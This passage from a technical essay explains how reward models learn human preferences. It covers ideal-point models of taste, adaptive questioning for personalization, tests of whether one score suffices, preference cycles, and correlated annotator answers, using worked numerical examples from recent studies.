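With all three pairs, the estimated weight is zero. Sofia then looks indifferent to length, or like an annotator who picks at random, although her preference is clear and consistent. With only the first pair, she looks like someone who always wants longer answers. The model would then rate a 900-word answer 6 points above a 300-word one, although for her it is 18 points worse.

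Adaptive selection may not uncover this mistake. In the dominance model, only the difference in length matters, so a choice between 100 and 300 words seems as informative as one between 700 and 900, even though only the second would show that Sofia's preference reverses.

The factor model can represent a best amount if the developer adds the square of the length as a feature. Expanding Sofia's formula gives

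−½(L − 3)² = 3L − ½L² − 4.5

The constant cancels in comparisons, so her weights are 3 for length and −½ for its square. All the formulas for choosing questions still apply, but with two weights to estimate instead of one.

If the developer already knows how quickly appeal falls with distance, only the ideal length is unknown, and each comparison tests whether it lies above or below the midpoint between the two lengths, as with the cups of coffee. If Sofia never made a mistake, five questions would narrow a range of 800 words to 25. Real people need more questions, because their choices are nearly random when the midpoint is close to their ideal. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes a similar search for how a person weighs one kind of classification error against another. *Computerized Adaptive Testing with the Zinnes and Griggs Pairwise Preference Ideal Point* (Stark and Chernyshenko,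 2011) studies adaptive tests that use an ideal-point model for pairs on a single trait.

Most AI research on personalization uses dominance models. An exception is PAL, which represents each user as an ideal point in a space that a neural network learns. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compared PAL with the paper's own dominance model. After 20 answers from each simulated user, PAL's responses beat non-personalized ones 61% of the time, compared with 85% for the dominance model. But each user had two traits, such as liking concise answers or liking verbose ones. None wanted a medium length, so the test couldn't show the advantage of an ideal point.

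### How few questions personalization needs

PReF, a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, first learns a small set of base reward functions from the choices of many users, then estimates a new user's weights on them. Using more than about six base functions brought little further improvement. To choose a question, the method finds the most uncertain combination of weights and has a language model write two responses that differ mainly on that combination. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

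They also tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each answered 15 comparisons and then judged 15 new pairs, each containing a response from GPT-4o and a version adapted to the volunteer's estimated taste. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is rare evidence from real users, but the study didn't show them responses adapted to somebody else, so some of the preference could come from changes that most people would have liked.

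An assistant can ask what the user wants instead of showing two responses. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a method for users the assistant knows nothing about. For each task, it selects five of 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and asks how much the user wants each one. It then predicts the user's answers for the other ten from correlations in earlier users' profiles.

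In one example, two simulated users ask why someone might walk to work. CAPE first asks both about a conversational tone. One strongly wants it and is asked about humour next, while the other strongly rejects it and is asked about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has found all three things each user cares about. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions asks both users the same five questions, and finds one of the three for the first user and none for the second.

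On a scale where 0% is a generic response and 100% is a response written with full knowledge of the user, CAPE averaged 80.8% across four kinds of task, while the model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 68.5%. Assuming that everyone has average preferences gave about 75.5% without asking any questions, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points.

Adapting the questions contributed little to that result. Five adaptive questions worked as well as six random ones, a far smaller saving than PReF's. This is probably because a random CAPE question is still directly about one criterion, whereas two random responses in PReF may hardly differ in anything the user cares about. The correlations between preferences mattered much more. Without them, the method was very slow to improve on assuming that the user had average preferences.

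Poor answers matter more when an assistant learns during use than in a separate test, because the answers it compares are the ones users receive. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, therefore count every poor answer against the system. Their simulated students each ask a tutor 24 questions. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles and the student chooses between the resulting answers. The "regret" is the sum of the two answers' shortfalls from the best style for that student. If the best style is worth 0.9 and the two shown are worth 0.7 and 0.5, the regret is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

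Even a system with perfect knowledge has some regret, because it must show two different styles. Puech and colleagues' method reduced the regret above this minimum by 44% to 48% compared with random pairs. Random pairs keep showing poor styles however much the system has learned, so this reduction doesn't measure how many questions the method saves. A language model simulated the students. Its choices matched those of each of two human judges on 73% to 74% of a sample of comparisons, slightly more often than the judges' choices matched each other.

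Other researchers want a model to infer a user's taste from a few example choices in its input, without a separate fitting step. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved that a simple transformer can fail at this even with unlimited examples. Their transformer averages the examples and applies one fixed linear rule to the result. If there is a single feature, and the responses always differ by one point on it, the average for a person with weight θ is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. A rule that is right for the first person multiplies the average by about 2.2, so it estimates the second person's weight as 2.1 instead of 4.

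As a remedy, the paper proposes recording how long people take to answer, since quick choices tend to signal strong preferences. It concludes that correct adaptation is impossible from choices alone, but the proof depends on the linear rule. In this example, inverting the tanh function would recover both weights exactly, and ordinary logistic regression, which PReF uses, has no such bias with enough data.

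Using personality traits may reduce the number of questions needed to predict someone's preferences. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict a person's choice among four options from preferences about unrelated subjects. Accuracy was 46% with no preferences in the input, 68% with five that reflected various Big Five traits, and 83% with five that reflected the trait relevant to the question. The 83% result requires someone to label the traits in advance. On a harder dataset that the researchers created, a system that had to find relevant preferences without labels reached 43%, compared with 30% for an ordinary search by topic. Language models wrote the preferences in both datasets, so the links between personality and taste may be tidier than in real people.

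Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods in *When Personalization Meets Reality* and found that personalization could lower scores on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. The possible benefit depends on how much people disagree. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, five annotators were unanimous on 51% of the pairs, and personalization cannot improve on a good shared model for those pairs.

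### What people say they want and what they reward

CAPE relies on users to describe their own preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well such descriptions match behaviour. It used data from PRISM, in which people rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated responses from 21 language models. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

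Length had the strongest association with the ratings, though the survey had no question about it. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. This held after accounting for other features of the text and which model wrote the response.

People's stated priorities barely predicted which measurable text features they rewarded. The researchers chose a text feature to represent each attribute, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. People who gave an attribute higher priority weighted its feature only 0.09 points more on average (standard error 0.08). But they gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that attribute, where the corresponding figure was 0.93. People's priorities therefore seem to be real, but simple text features capture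 them poorly.

People's concrete requests in other conversations predicted how much weight they gave length, but their relative priorities among the survey's attributes didn't. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. To learn how long its answers should be, an assistant should therefore ask about length, or show two answers of different lengths, instead of asking how much the user values helpfulness. CAPE's experiments couldn't detect this problem because a judge scored the responses against the same criteria that the simulated users had described.

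People also differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's ratings, and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. A single weight per person can't show how many people, like Sofia, prefer a length in the middle.

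Measuring the weight one person gives to response length is much harder than showing that people differ. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations. In simulations based on the estimated differences between people, weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.044. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, a reliability of 0.80 would take about 250 conversations. An adaptive test would probably need fewer, because it could select responses that differ in length, which PRISM did not do. It would still need varied prompts, because a person's weight also changed from one conversation to the next.

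With so little data per person, personal information hardly improved predictions. A model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two responses a person rated higher in 65.8% of cases. The most useful personal information raised that accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average person raised it by 1.11.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reached a very different result with the same dataset. Like PReF, their method learns base reward functions and then a set of weights for each new user, but it doesn't choose the questions. With about four example choices per person, it predicted new users' preferences with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for a shared reward model. The two studies used different pairs of responses, and the shared model in *LoRe* may have been a weaker baseline. One could check by giving each new user somebody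 else's weights. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the improvement would have little to do with personal taste.

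## Unidimensionality, or whether one scale is enough

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, whoever the user is. According to Lambert's lecture, that score has to cover helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Psychometricians similarly assume that one scale is enough when they give a student a single score for a whole test, and they have several ways to check that assumption.

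### Three different claims

A test is unidimensional if one number per person, θ, accounts for the systematic differences between people's answers. Formally, among people with the same θ, answers to different questions are independent:

P(answers 1 to n | θ) = P(answer 1 | θ) × ... × P(answer n | θ)

and the probability of a right answer never falls as θ rises. If this takes two numbers per person, such as skill in algebra and skill in reading, the test has two dimensions.

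A shared reward model assumes even more. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference r(A) − r(B) is the same for everybody, so people's answers differ only by chance. Someone who says that one scale is enough for preferences may mean any of three things:

- **One dimension of quality:** responses that are better in one respect are better in all of them, so ratings of accuracy, clarity and warmth rise and fall together.
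- **One shared ordering:** everyone would rank the responses the same way if nobody made mistakes.
- **One dominant factor:** responses differ in several ways and people disagree, but a single score predicts their choices well enough for some purpose.

People can agree on one ordering even when quality has several dimensions, for example if everyone counts accuracy twice as much as brevity. They can also disagree when only one dimension varies, as when cups of coffee differ only in sugar and people prefer different amounts. Whether one factor is dominant enough depends on what the score is for. A score that is reliable for screening out wrong drug doses may not help in choosing a tone.

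### How psychometricians test for one dimension

Suppose again that 70% of annotators like detailed answers, 30% like brief ones, and everyone picks the response they favour 90% of the time. The detailed answer then wins 66% of its comparisons with a brief one, and a model with one score per response can fit this exactly. But if the same people answer two such comparisons, 57% of them choose the detailed answer both times, while the model predicts 44%.

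Factor analysis of residuals looks for patterns like this. A residual is the actual answer, coded as 1 or 0, minus the probability the model predicted. If one dimension is enough, the residuals for different questions are roughly uncorrelated. In this example their correlation is 0.60. With many questions, the analysis would group those that involve length.

Fit statistics measure whether answers are as noisy as the model predicts. A common one averages the squared residuals after dividing each by its expected variance, so a value near 1 means a good fit. Here it would be 1.80 for people who like brief answers and 0.66 for everyone else. Analysts can also fit models with one and two dimensions and check which predicts new answers better. The single score would predict 66% of these choices correctly, and a model that accounted for who likes brief answers would predict 90%.

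All of these tests need several answers from each person. If everybody answers only one comparison, the developer learns that detailed answers win 66% of the time, which could equally happen if everyone had identical tastes and the score difference were 0.66. Factor analysis also works best when many people answer the same questions, which preference datasets rarely allow. MultiPref has four annotators per comparison. In PRISM, each participant judged responses from their own conversations, so different participants' judgements don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues call learning several dimensions from such data ill-posed. They used language models to simulate users and add 50 judgements for each PRISM prompt.

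### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* counts a comparison as contested if annotators favoured opposite responses, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were contested. The paper then examines samples of these comparisons to work out why people disagreed. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

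| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

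The percentages are rough, because the researchers checked their categories on only 50 comparisons per dataset and agreed moderately well about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Still, most of the causes are differences in taste or interpretation, which is evidence against one shared ordering. We can't infer the number of dimensions from the number of causes, because some causes may go together. For example, people who like short answers may also like plain formatting, in which case length and format would belong to one dimension.

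Reward models' scores barely reflect these disagreements. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when annotators agreed on which was better, 1.22 points when they disagreed, and 0.86 points when most called the pair a tie.

### How many dimensions researchers have found

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 30 measures on which people rated language models. Four factors each explained more variance than a single measure would, and the four-factor model was more stable than those with three or five. But when the researchers tested the five separate qualities they had expected, the estimated correlation between two of them, task effectiveness and reasoning, was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the data gave no basis for telling the two apart. People may rate a model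 highly on everything if they like it. The result gives some support to treating quality as one dimension, but it doesn't show that people like the same models.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 550,000 comparisons to look for dimensions in the responses themselves. For each comparison, they subtracted the reward model's internal features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one, then found the directions in which these differences varied most. The first direction alone predicted choices on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, about as well as a trained single score (73.5% compared with 73.3%). Combining more directions improved the predictions until there were about 100.

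The analysis didn't use any information about who made each choice, so the 100 directions describe how texts differ, and some of those differences may not matter to anyone. The result therefore doesn't mean that human taste has 100 dimensions. On a benchmark that asks for the better response by a stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour, accuracy was 71.4% with one score and 90.0% with 100 directions weighted using five examples per criterion. Random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from adapting to the criterion. With a larger reward model, however, random directions did slightly worse than the single score.

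To learn how people differ, we need to know who made each choice. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 dimensions and used held-out data to choose the number. The table compares their results with those of a single Bradley-Terry score, averaged over people in the training data and new people.

| Data | One score | Several dimensions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 8.5 |
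| Reddit summaries, 100 choices per training user | 60.0% | 65.6% | 5.6 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 choices per training user | 63.7% | 66.5% | 2.8 |

On the Reddit summaries, half of the gain disappeared when each training user supplied 50 more choices, so part of it came from the single score having too little data. Dong and colleagues report that the five annotators who had judged the most Reddit summaries each agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of the comparisons. This overstates their agreement somewhat, because each person's vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would each match the majority 69% of the time. Even so, a single score that always predicted the majority would be far more accurate than any model in the table. For these data, improving the shared score therefore has more potential than adding dimensions. Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM supports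 the same conclusion.

Shenfeld and colleagues' figure of about six useful dimensions comes from the version of PRISM with simulated judgements, so it may reflect the personas that the language models played as much as it reflects people. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, their model's AUC was 10% to 15% higher than that of a single reward.

A different approach works even when the data don't identify the annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained a model to give each response a mean score and a variance. A response that some people love and others hate gets a large variance, because it wins close to half its comparisons even against much worse or much better responses. They then calculated the share of the total variance in scores that the response's text explains. In Anthropic's data, this was 0.89 for comparisons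 about helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness, and only 0.53 for the two combined. The method correctly detected that annotators had applied two criteria, without labels showing which criterion each comparison used. However, it can't separate differences in taste from ordinary inconsistency, which also raises the variance.

### Three groups that form a cycle

Lower accuracy is only one cost of using a single score when people disagree. The score can also depend on which comparisons the developer happened to ask. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank responses X, Y and Z as follows, and never make mistakes:

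- Group 1: X, then Y, then Z
- Group 2: Y, then Z, then X
- Group 3: Z, then X, then Y

Groups 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, groups 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and groups 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

A majority of two to one has log-odds of ln 2, or 0.69. To reproduce all three majorities, X would have to score 0.69 above Y, Y 0.69 above Z, and Z 0.69 above X. These differences add up to 2.08, but the differences around any cycle of scores must add up to zero. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are therefore a compromise that depends on the pairs in the data.

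| Pairs asked, equally often | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| X–Y and Y–Z | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | X beats Z 80% of the time | 33% |
| X–Y and Z–X | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | Z beats Y 80% of the time | 33% |
| Y–Z and Z–X | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | Y beats X 80% of the time | 33% |

Three developers could ask the same population and get three different winners. More data wouldn't help. With 1,000 answers to each of two pairs, the standard error of each 0.69 step is 0.07, but the prediction for the third pair is still badly wrong. Even if the developer does ask about Z and X, but only a tenth as often as about the other pairs, X still comes out 0.52 above Y and Y 0.52 above Z.

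This happens whenever the model is wrong, with or without a cycle. Let q(A, B) be the share of comparisons that involve A and B, and p(A, B) the true share of people who prefer A. With unlimited data, the fitted scores minimize

the sum over all pairs of q(A, B) × KL(p(A, B), predicted probability)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler information between the two probabilities. If some set of scores predicts every p exactly, every term is zero and the shares q don't matter. If no set of scores does, the shares decide which errors the model tolerates. Adaptive selection changes the shares, so it changes what the developer is estimating as well as how precisely. This is a different problem from the inflated reliability in adaptive comparative judgement, which comes from chance.

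Some rules for selecting the next pair are more likely than others to miss a wrong prediction. Suppose a developer starts by asking people to compare X with Y and Y with Z, and the model wrongly predicts that X beats Z 80% of the time. Then p(1 − p) is 0.16 for X–Z and 0.22 for each of the other pairs. A rule that picks the least predictable pair will keep asking about X–Y and Y–Z and never discover the mistake. D-optimal selection also takes into account the variance of each estimated difference, which is twice as large for X–Z because nobody has compared them directly. It would therefore select X–Z next, and the answers would bring the scores closer together.

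The cycle also shows that at least two features of the responses must matter. If the three responses differed only in length, and everyone liked a response less the further it was from their ideal length, the middle one could never be anybody's last choice. In the example, each response is the last choice of one group.

It is hard to know how common such cycles are in preference data. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 compare only two responses to each prompt, but a cycle needs at least three. Even with three responses, detecting a cycle as strong as this one with reasonable confidence (three standard errors) would take about 28 answers per pair. If the majorities were only 55%, it would take about 300 answers per pair.

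### What a single score measures when people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if a developer compares every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry score ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to a response's average chance of beating the others. This happens because when the model fits as well as possible, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, apart from a small correction if the developer penalizes large scores. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. In the cycle, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the scores are equal.

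The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. Adaptive selection violates the second assumption because it deliberately chooses which pairs to compare.

Even when the theorem applies, the Borda count can rank responses differently than a developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose including this information makes a response one point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the rest. The average gain is 3.2 points, but the response that includes the information loses 80% of its comparisons with the one that doesn't. The Borda count and average benefit rank responses the same way if people's deviations from the average follow the same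 distribution for every response and are independent across responses. In general, though, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that this is impossible even with two groups and two responses.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator whose favourite response has one strong rival can help the favourite by voting against the rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other response.

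A response's average win rate depends on its opponents, so adding near-copies of one response can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the developer adds a copy of X to the cycle and again asks about all pairs equally often. Z beats both versions of X two to one, so its average win rate rises to 56%. Y loses to both, so its rate falls to 44%. The scores become 0.17 for Z, 0 for both versions of X and −0.17 for Y, so X, Y and Z are no longer tied, although nobody's opinion has changed. This could easily happen in practice, because a language model often writes several similar responses to a prompt.

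Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. If each copy of X counts half, the three-way tie returns. They proved that, with this weighting, adding a close copy of a response changes the scores only slightly. In an experiment with one prompt and language models as annotators, adding copies changed the scores of the ordinary reward model significantly more than those of the weighted one. The method needs no extra labels, but it needs a measure of similarity that matches what people care about.

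### Whether more features help

Giving the reward model a richer description of each response does not by itself solve the problem, because even a model with 4,096 features outputs a single number. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the loss of such a model into two parts, after setting aside the unavoidable noise in people's choices. The embedding loss arises when the features treat different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises when no single score can fit the preferences that the features do distinguish.

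In the cycle, suppose the features can't distinguish X from Z. The model then treats them as one response, which beats Y half of the time because X wins two thirds of its comparisons with Y and Z wins one third. Equal scores fit this exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and all the loss is embedding loss. If the developer adds a feature that separates X from Z, the embedding loss disappears but the cycle becomes visible, and all the loss is agreement cost. The total loss is 0.057 per comparison in both cases.

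Dong, Yu and Poupart found the same pattern in simulated data and in people's preferences for jokes and sushi. As they added features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. But if the richer features include all the information in the simpler ones, the model can ignore the additions, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. Any increase in the total must then come from how the model was fitted, for example from limited data. However many features are added, a cycle of preferences still can't fit on one scale.

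### What the alternatives cost in labels

A developer who wants to represent disagreement can give each person a list of weights instead of assuming one set for everybody. Learning the dimensions is expensive. Fifty judgements on each of PRISM's roughly 3,000 prompts come to 150,000 labels, or $150,000 at a dollar each, which helps explain why Shenfeld and colleagues simulated the labels. Each new user also has to answer questions. Shenfeld and colleagues asked for 15 answers, while Dong, Hu and colleagues tested methods with 30, 100 and 300.

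A model of preferences needs fewer parameters if we assume that a few dimensions underlie all tastes. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) makes this assumption for a model that relates users' characteristics to features of responses. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features, the full model has 81,920 parameters, while a version with three underlying dimensions has 12,348.

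Another option is to assume a few groups, each with its own scores. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends such mixtures for finding structure in disagreement. Finding the groups requires at least two answers from each person. In the cycle example, one third of people prefer both X to Y and Y to Z. If everyone instead had the same two-to-one tendencies and answered independently, 44% would give both answers, but with only one answer per person we couldn't tell the two populations apart.

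Each group's scores are also estimated from only that group's answers, so three equal groups need about three times as many labels for the same precision. Protecting a small group takes even more labels. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes MaxMin training, which maximizes the reward of whichever group is worst off. If that group is 10% of the annotators and the developer samples people at random, measuring its scores as precisely as the whole population's takes ten times as many labels.

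Some researchers drop scores and train a model to predict directly which of two responses people prefer, which lets it represent a cycle. But ten responses have 45 pairs, and without shared features each pair needs its own estimate. If all the choices are close to 50%, estimating every difference in log-odds with a standard error of 0.5 takes 720 labels, compared with 144 under the Bradley-Terry model. A neural network that generalizes across similar pairs would need fewer. Training the language model also changes, because a cycle has no best response. In the example, the language model could give X, Y and Z a third of the time each, so that no fixed response would beat it more than half of the time.

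Developers can also keep one score and treat it as a summary. Modelling the spread of opinion along with the average requires no extra labels and can prevent some harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When they instead ranked responses by the low end of each one's estimated range of scores, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

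A summary still requires deciding in advance how much weight each kind of pair gets. A developer who selects comparisons adaptively can then reweight the answers to match, as they would for groups of annotators who gave too few answers. This works only if the selection rule gives every pair some chance of being chosen.

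## Local independence and answers that influence one another

People who like brief answers repeatedly pick the shorter response, and a model with a weight for brevity can account for this. Answers can also be connected for reasons unrelated to lasting tastes. An annotator who misunderstands a prompt may misjudge every response to it, and one who has just read a brilliant response may judge the next one more harshly. IRT assumes that there are no connections of this second kind. When there are, the results can look more precise than they are, as van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023) note in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models*.

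### What the assumption says

Answers are locally independent if their joint probability equals the product of their separate probabilities, all conditional on the latent trait and the item parameters.

In the Bradley-Terry model, response scores take the place of θ. Reward-model training adds up the log-probabilities of the individual choices, and this sum equals the log-probability of the whole dataset only if the choices are independent.

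Suppose two physics questions use the same graph, and a student has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. If the answers are independent, the student gets both right 25% of the time. But if both answers depend only on whether the student reads the graph correctly, the student gets both right half the time and both wrong the other half. The second answer then gives no new information about the student, although the Rasch model counts it as independent evidence.

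A missing dimension also makes answers dependent, but adding the omitted trait to the model removes that dependence. If 30% of annotators like brief answers, their choices about length are independent once the model accounts for that preference. A student who misreads one graph, however, isn't especially likely to misread the next, so answers about the same graph can be dependent even in a test of a single ability. An answer may also change a later one directly, for example if one question gives away the solution to another. Truong and Koyejo describe network models, which have no latent trait and explain all correlations between answers by direct connections. They add that it's often impossible to tell from data which kind of model is right.

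### Several pairs from one ranking

Annotators can rank several responses faster than they can compare them two at a time. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but these pairs aren't independent, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response can appear in eight separate updates. Putting all the pairs from one prompt in a single update stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the model processed each response only once. The penalty is still an average of Bradley-Terry penalties, as if each pair were a separate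 choice.

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a whole. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))]

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce model of rankings is the Bradley-Terry model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that if the true reward is linear in known features, estimates fitted to whole rankings and estimates fitted to the separate pairs both converge to it. The estimates fitted to whole rankings have smaller variance in large samples.

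Because of this dependence, a pair from a ranking of four equally good responses is worth only 0.6 of an independent comparison, and a pair from a ranking of nine only 0.3. In a ranking of K such responses, each is equally likely to beat any number of the others from 0 to K − 1, so its number of wins has a variance of (K² − 1)/12. In K − 1 independent comparisons, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The second variance is 3/(K + 1) times the first, so each pair is worth that fraction of an independent comparison.

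| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth in independent comparisons, fitted as pairs | Worth in independent comparisons, fitted as a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out that splitting a ranking into pairs discards its joint structure. In this example, that loses only 6% of the information for four responses and 12% for nine. Counting the pairs as independent is a much bigger mistake, because it overstates the information in a ranking of nine more than threefold. Rankings may still be efficient, since an annotator reads nine responses to produce the equivalent of 10.8 comparisons, which would otherwise require reading about 22 responses.

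*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that, under the Plackett-Luce model, pairs with no response in common are independent. A developer could therefore keep four such pairs from a ranking of nine responses and treat them as four ordinary comparisons, but this would discard more than half the information in the ranking. Even these pairs will be related if the annotator misunderstood the prompt, which the model doesn't account for.

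### What correlated answers are worth

Survey statisticians express such losses as a design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Leslie Kish's formula for clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers in each cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

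Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model to an old one and collects six comparisons on each of 100 prompts. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the 600 answers carry as much information as 240 independent ones. With a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 6.3 percentage points, whereas ignoring the correlation would give 4.0.

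Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts helps little. With 36 comparisons on each prompt, the developer would have 3,600 answers worth 313 independent ones. The answers about any one prompt are together worth at most 1/ρ independent answers, or 3.3 here, however many there are. Spreading the original 600 comparisons over 600 prompts would avoid the loss.

### How strongly answers are correlated

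The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent answers. These were models' answers, though, not preferences. For votes on Chatbot Arena, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors, because votes rarely share a prompt.

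Annotators can be a bigger source of dependence than prompts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories by different language models. The correlation between answers about the same pair of stories was only 0.030. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o overall in at least 99.9% of random resamples of the story pairs, but the preference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also allowed for differences between annotators.

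Even a tiny correlation matters when each annotator answers hundreds of questions. InstructGPT's reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 for each of its approximately 40 contractors. If the correlation among each contractor's answers were just 0.01, the design effect would be about 9. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among annotators in RLHF.

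One result suggests that the InstructGPT contractors' personal habits had limited influence. The team divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors in the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy.

Repeated judgements from the same language model can be strongly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item of a benchmark ten times. The correlation between repeated judgements was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A model that judges the same item again mostly repeats its errors, even if it has no memory of its earlier answer.

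### The influence of the previous question

A rater who has picked the response on the left three times in a row may feel that the one on the right is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. A poor response can make the next one look better by contrast. Raters may also anchor on their last rating and adjust too little from it.

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) tested whether a worker's previous answer helps predict the next one after allowing for the answer experts gave. In one task, workers read about two events and said which had happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, the odds of giving an answer were 0.57 times as high if they had just given the same answer as if they had just given the other one. If nothing else favoured either answer, such a worker would repeat the previous answer 43% of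 the time.

Ratings of translations showed the opposite pattern. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' scores only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Among reliable workers, the effect shrank by about two thirds over 100 translations. Mathur and colleagues recommend a different random order for each worker, which turns the bias into noise that averages out.

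Such influences can bias ratings while making them more consistent, so a developer who checks only consistency may prefer the biased ratings. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people who saw an anchor value before rating chatbots gave ratings closer to that value, and their ratings were generally more consistent.

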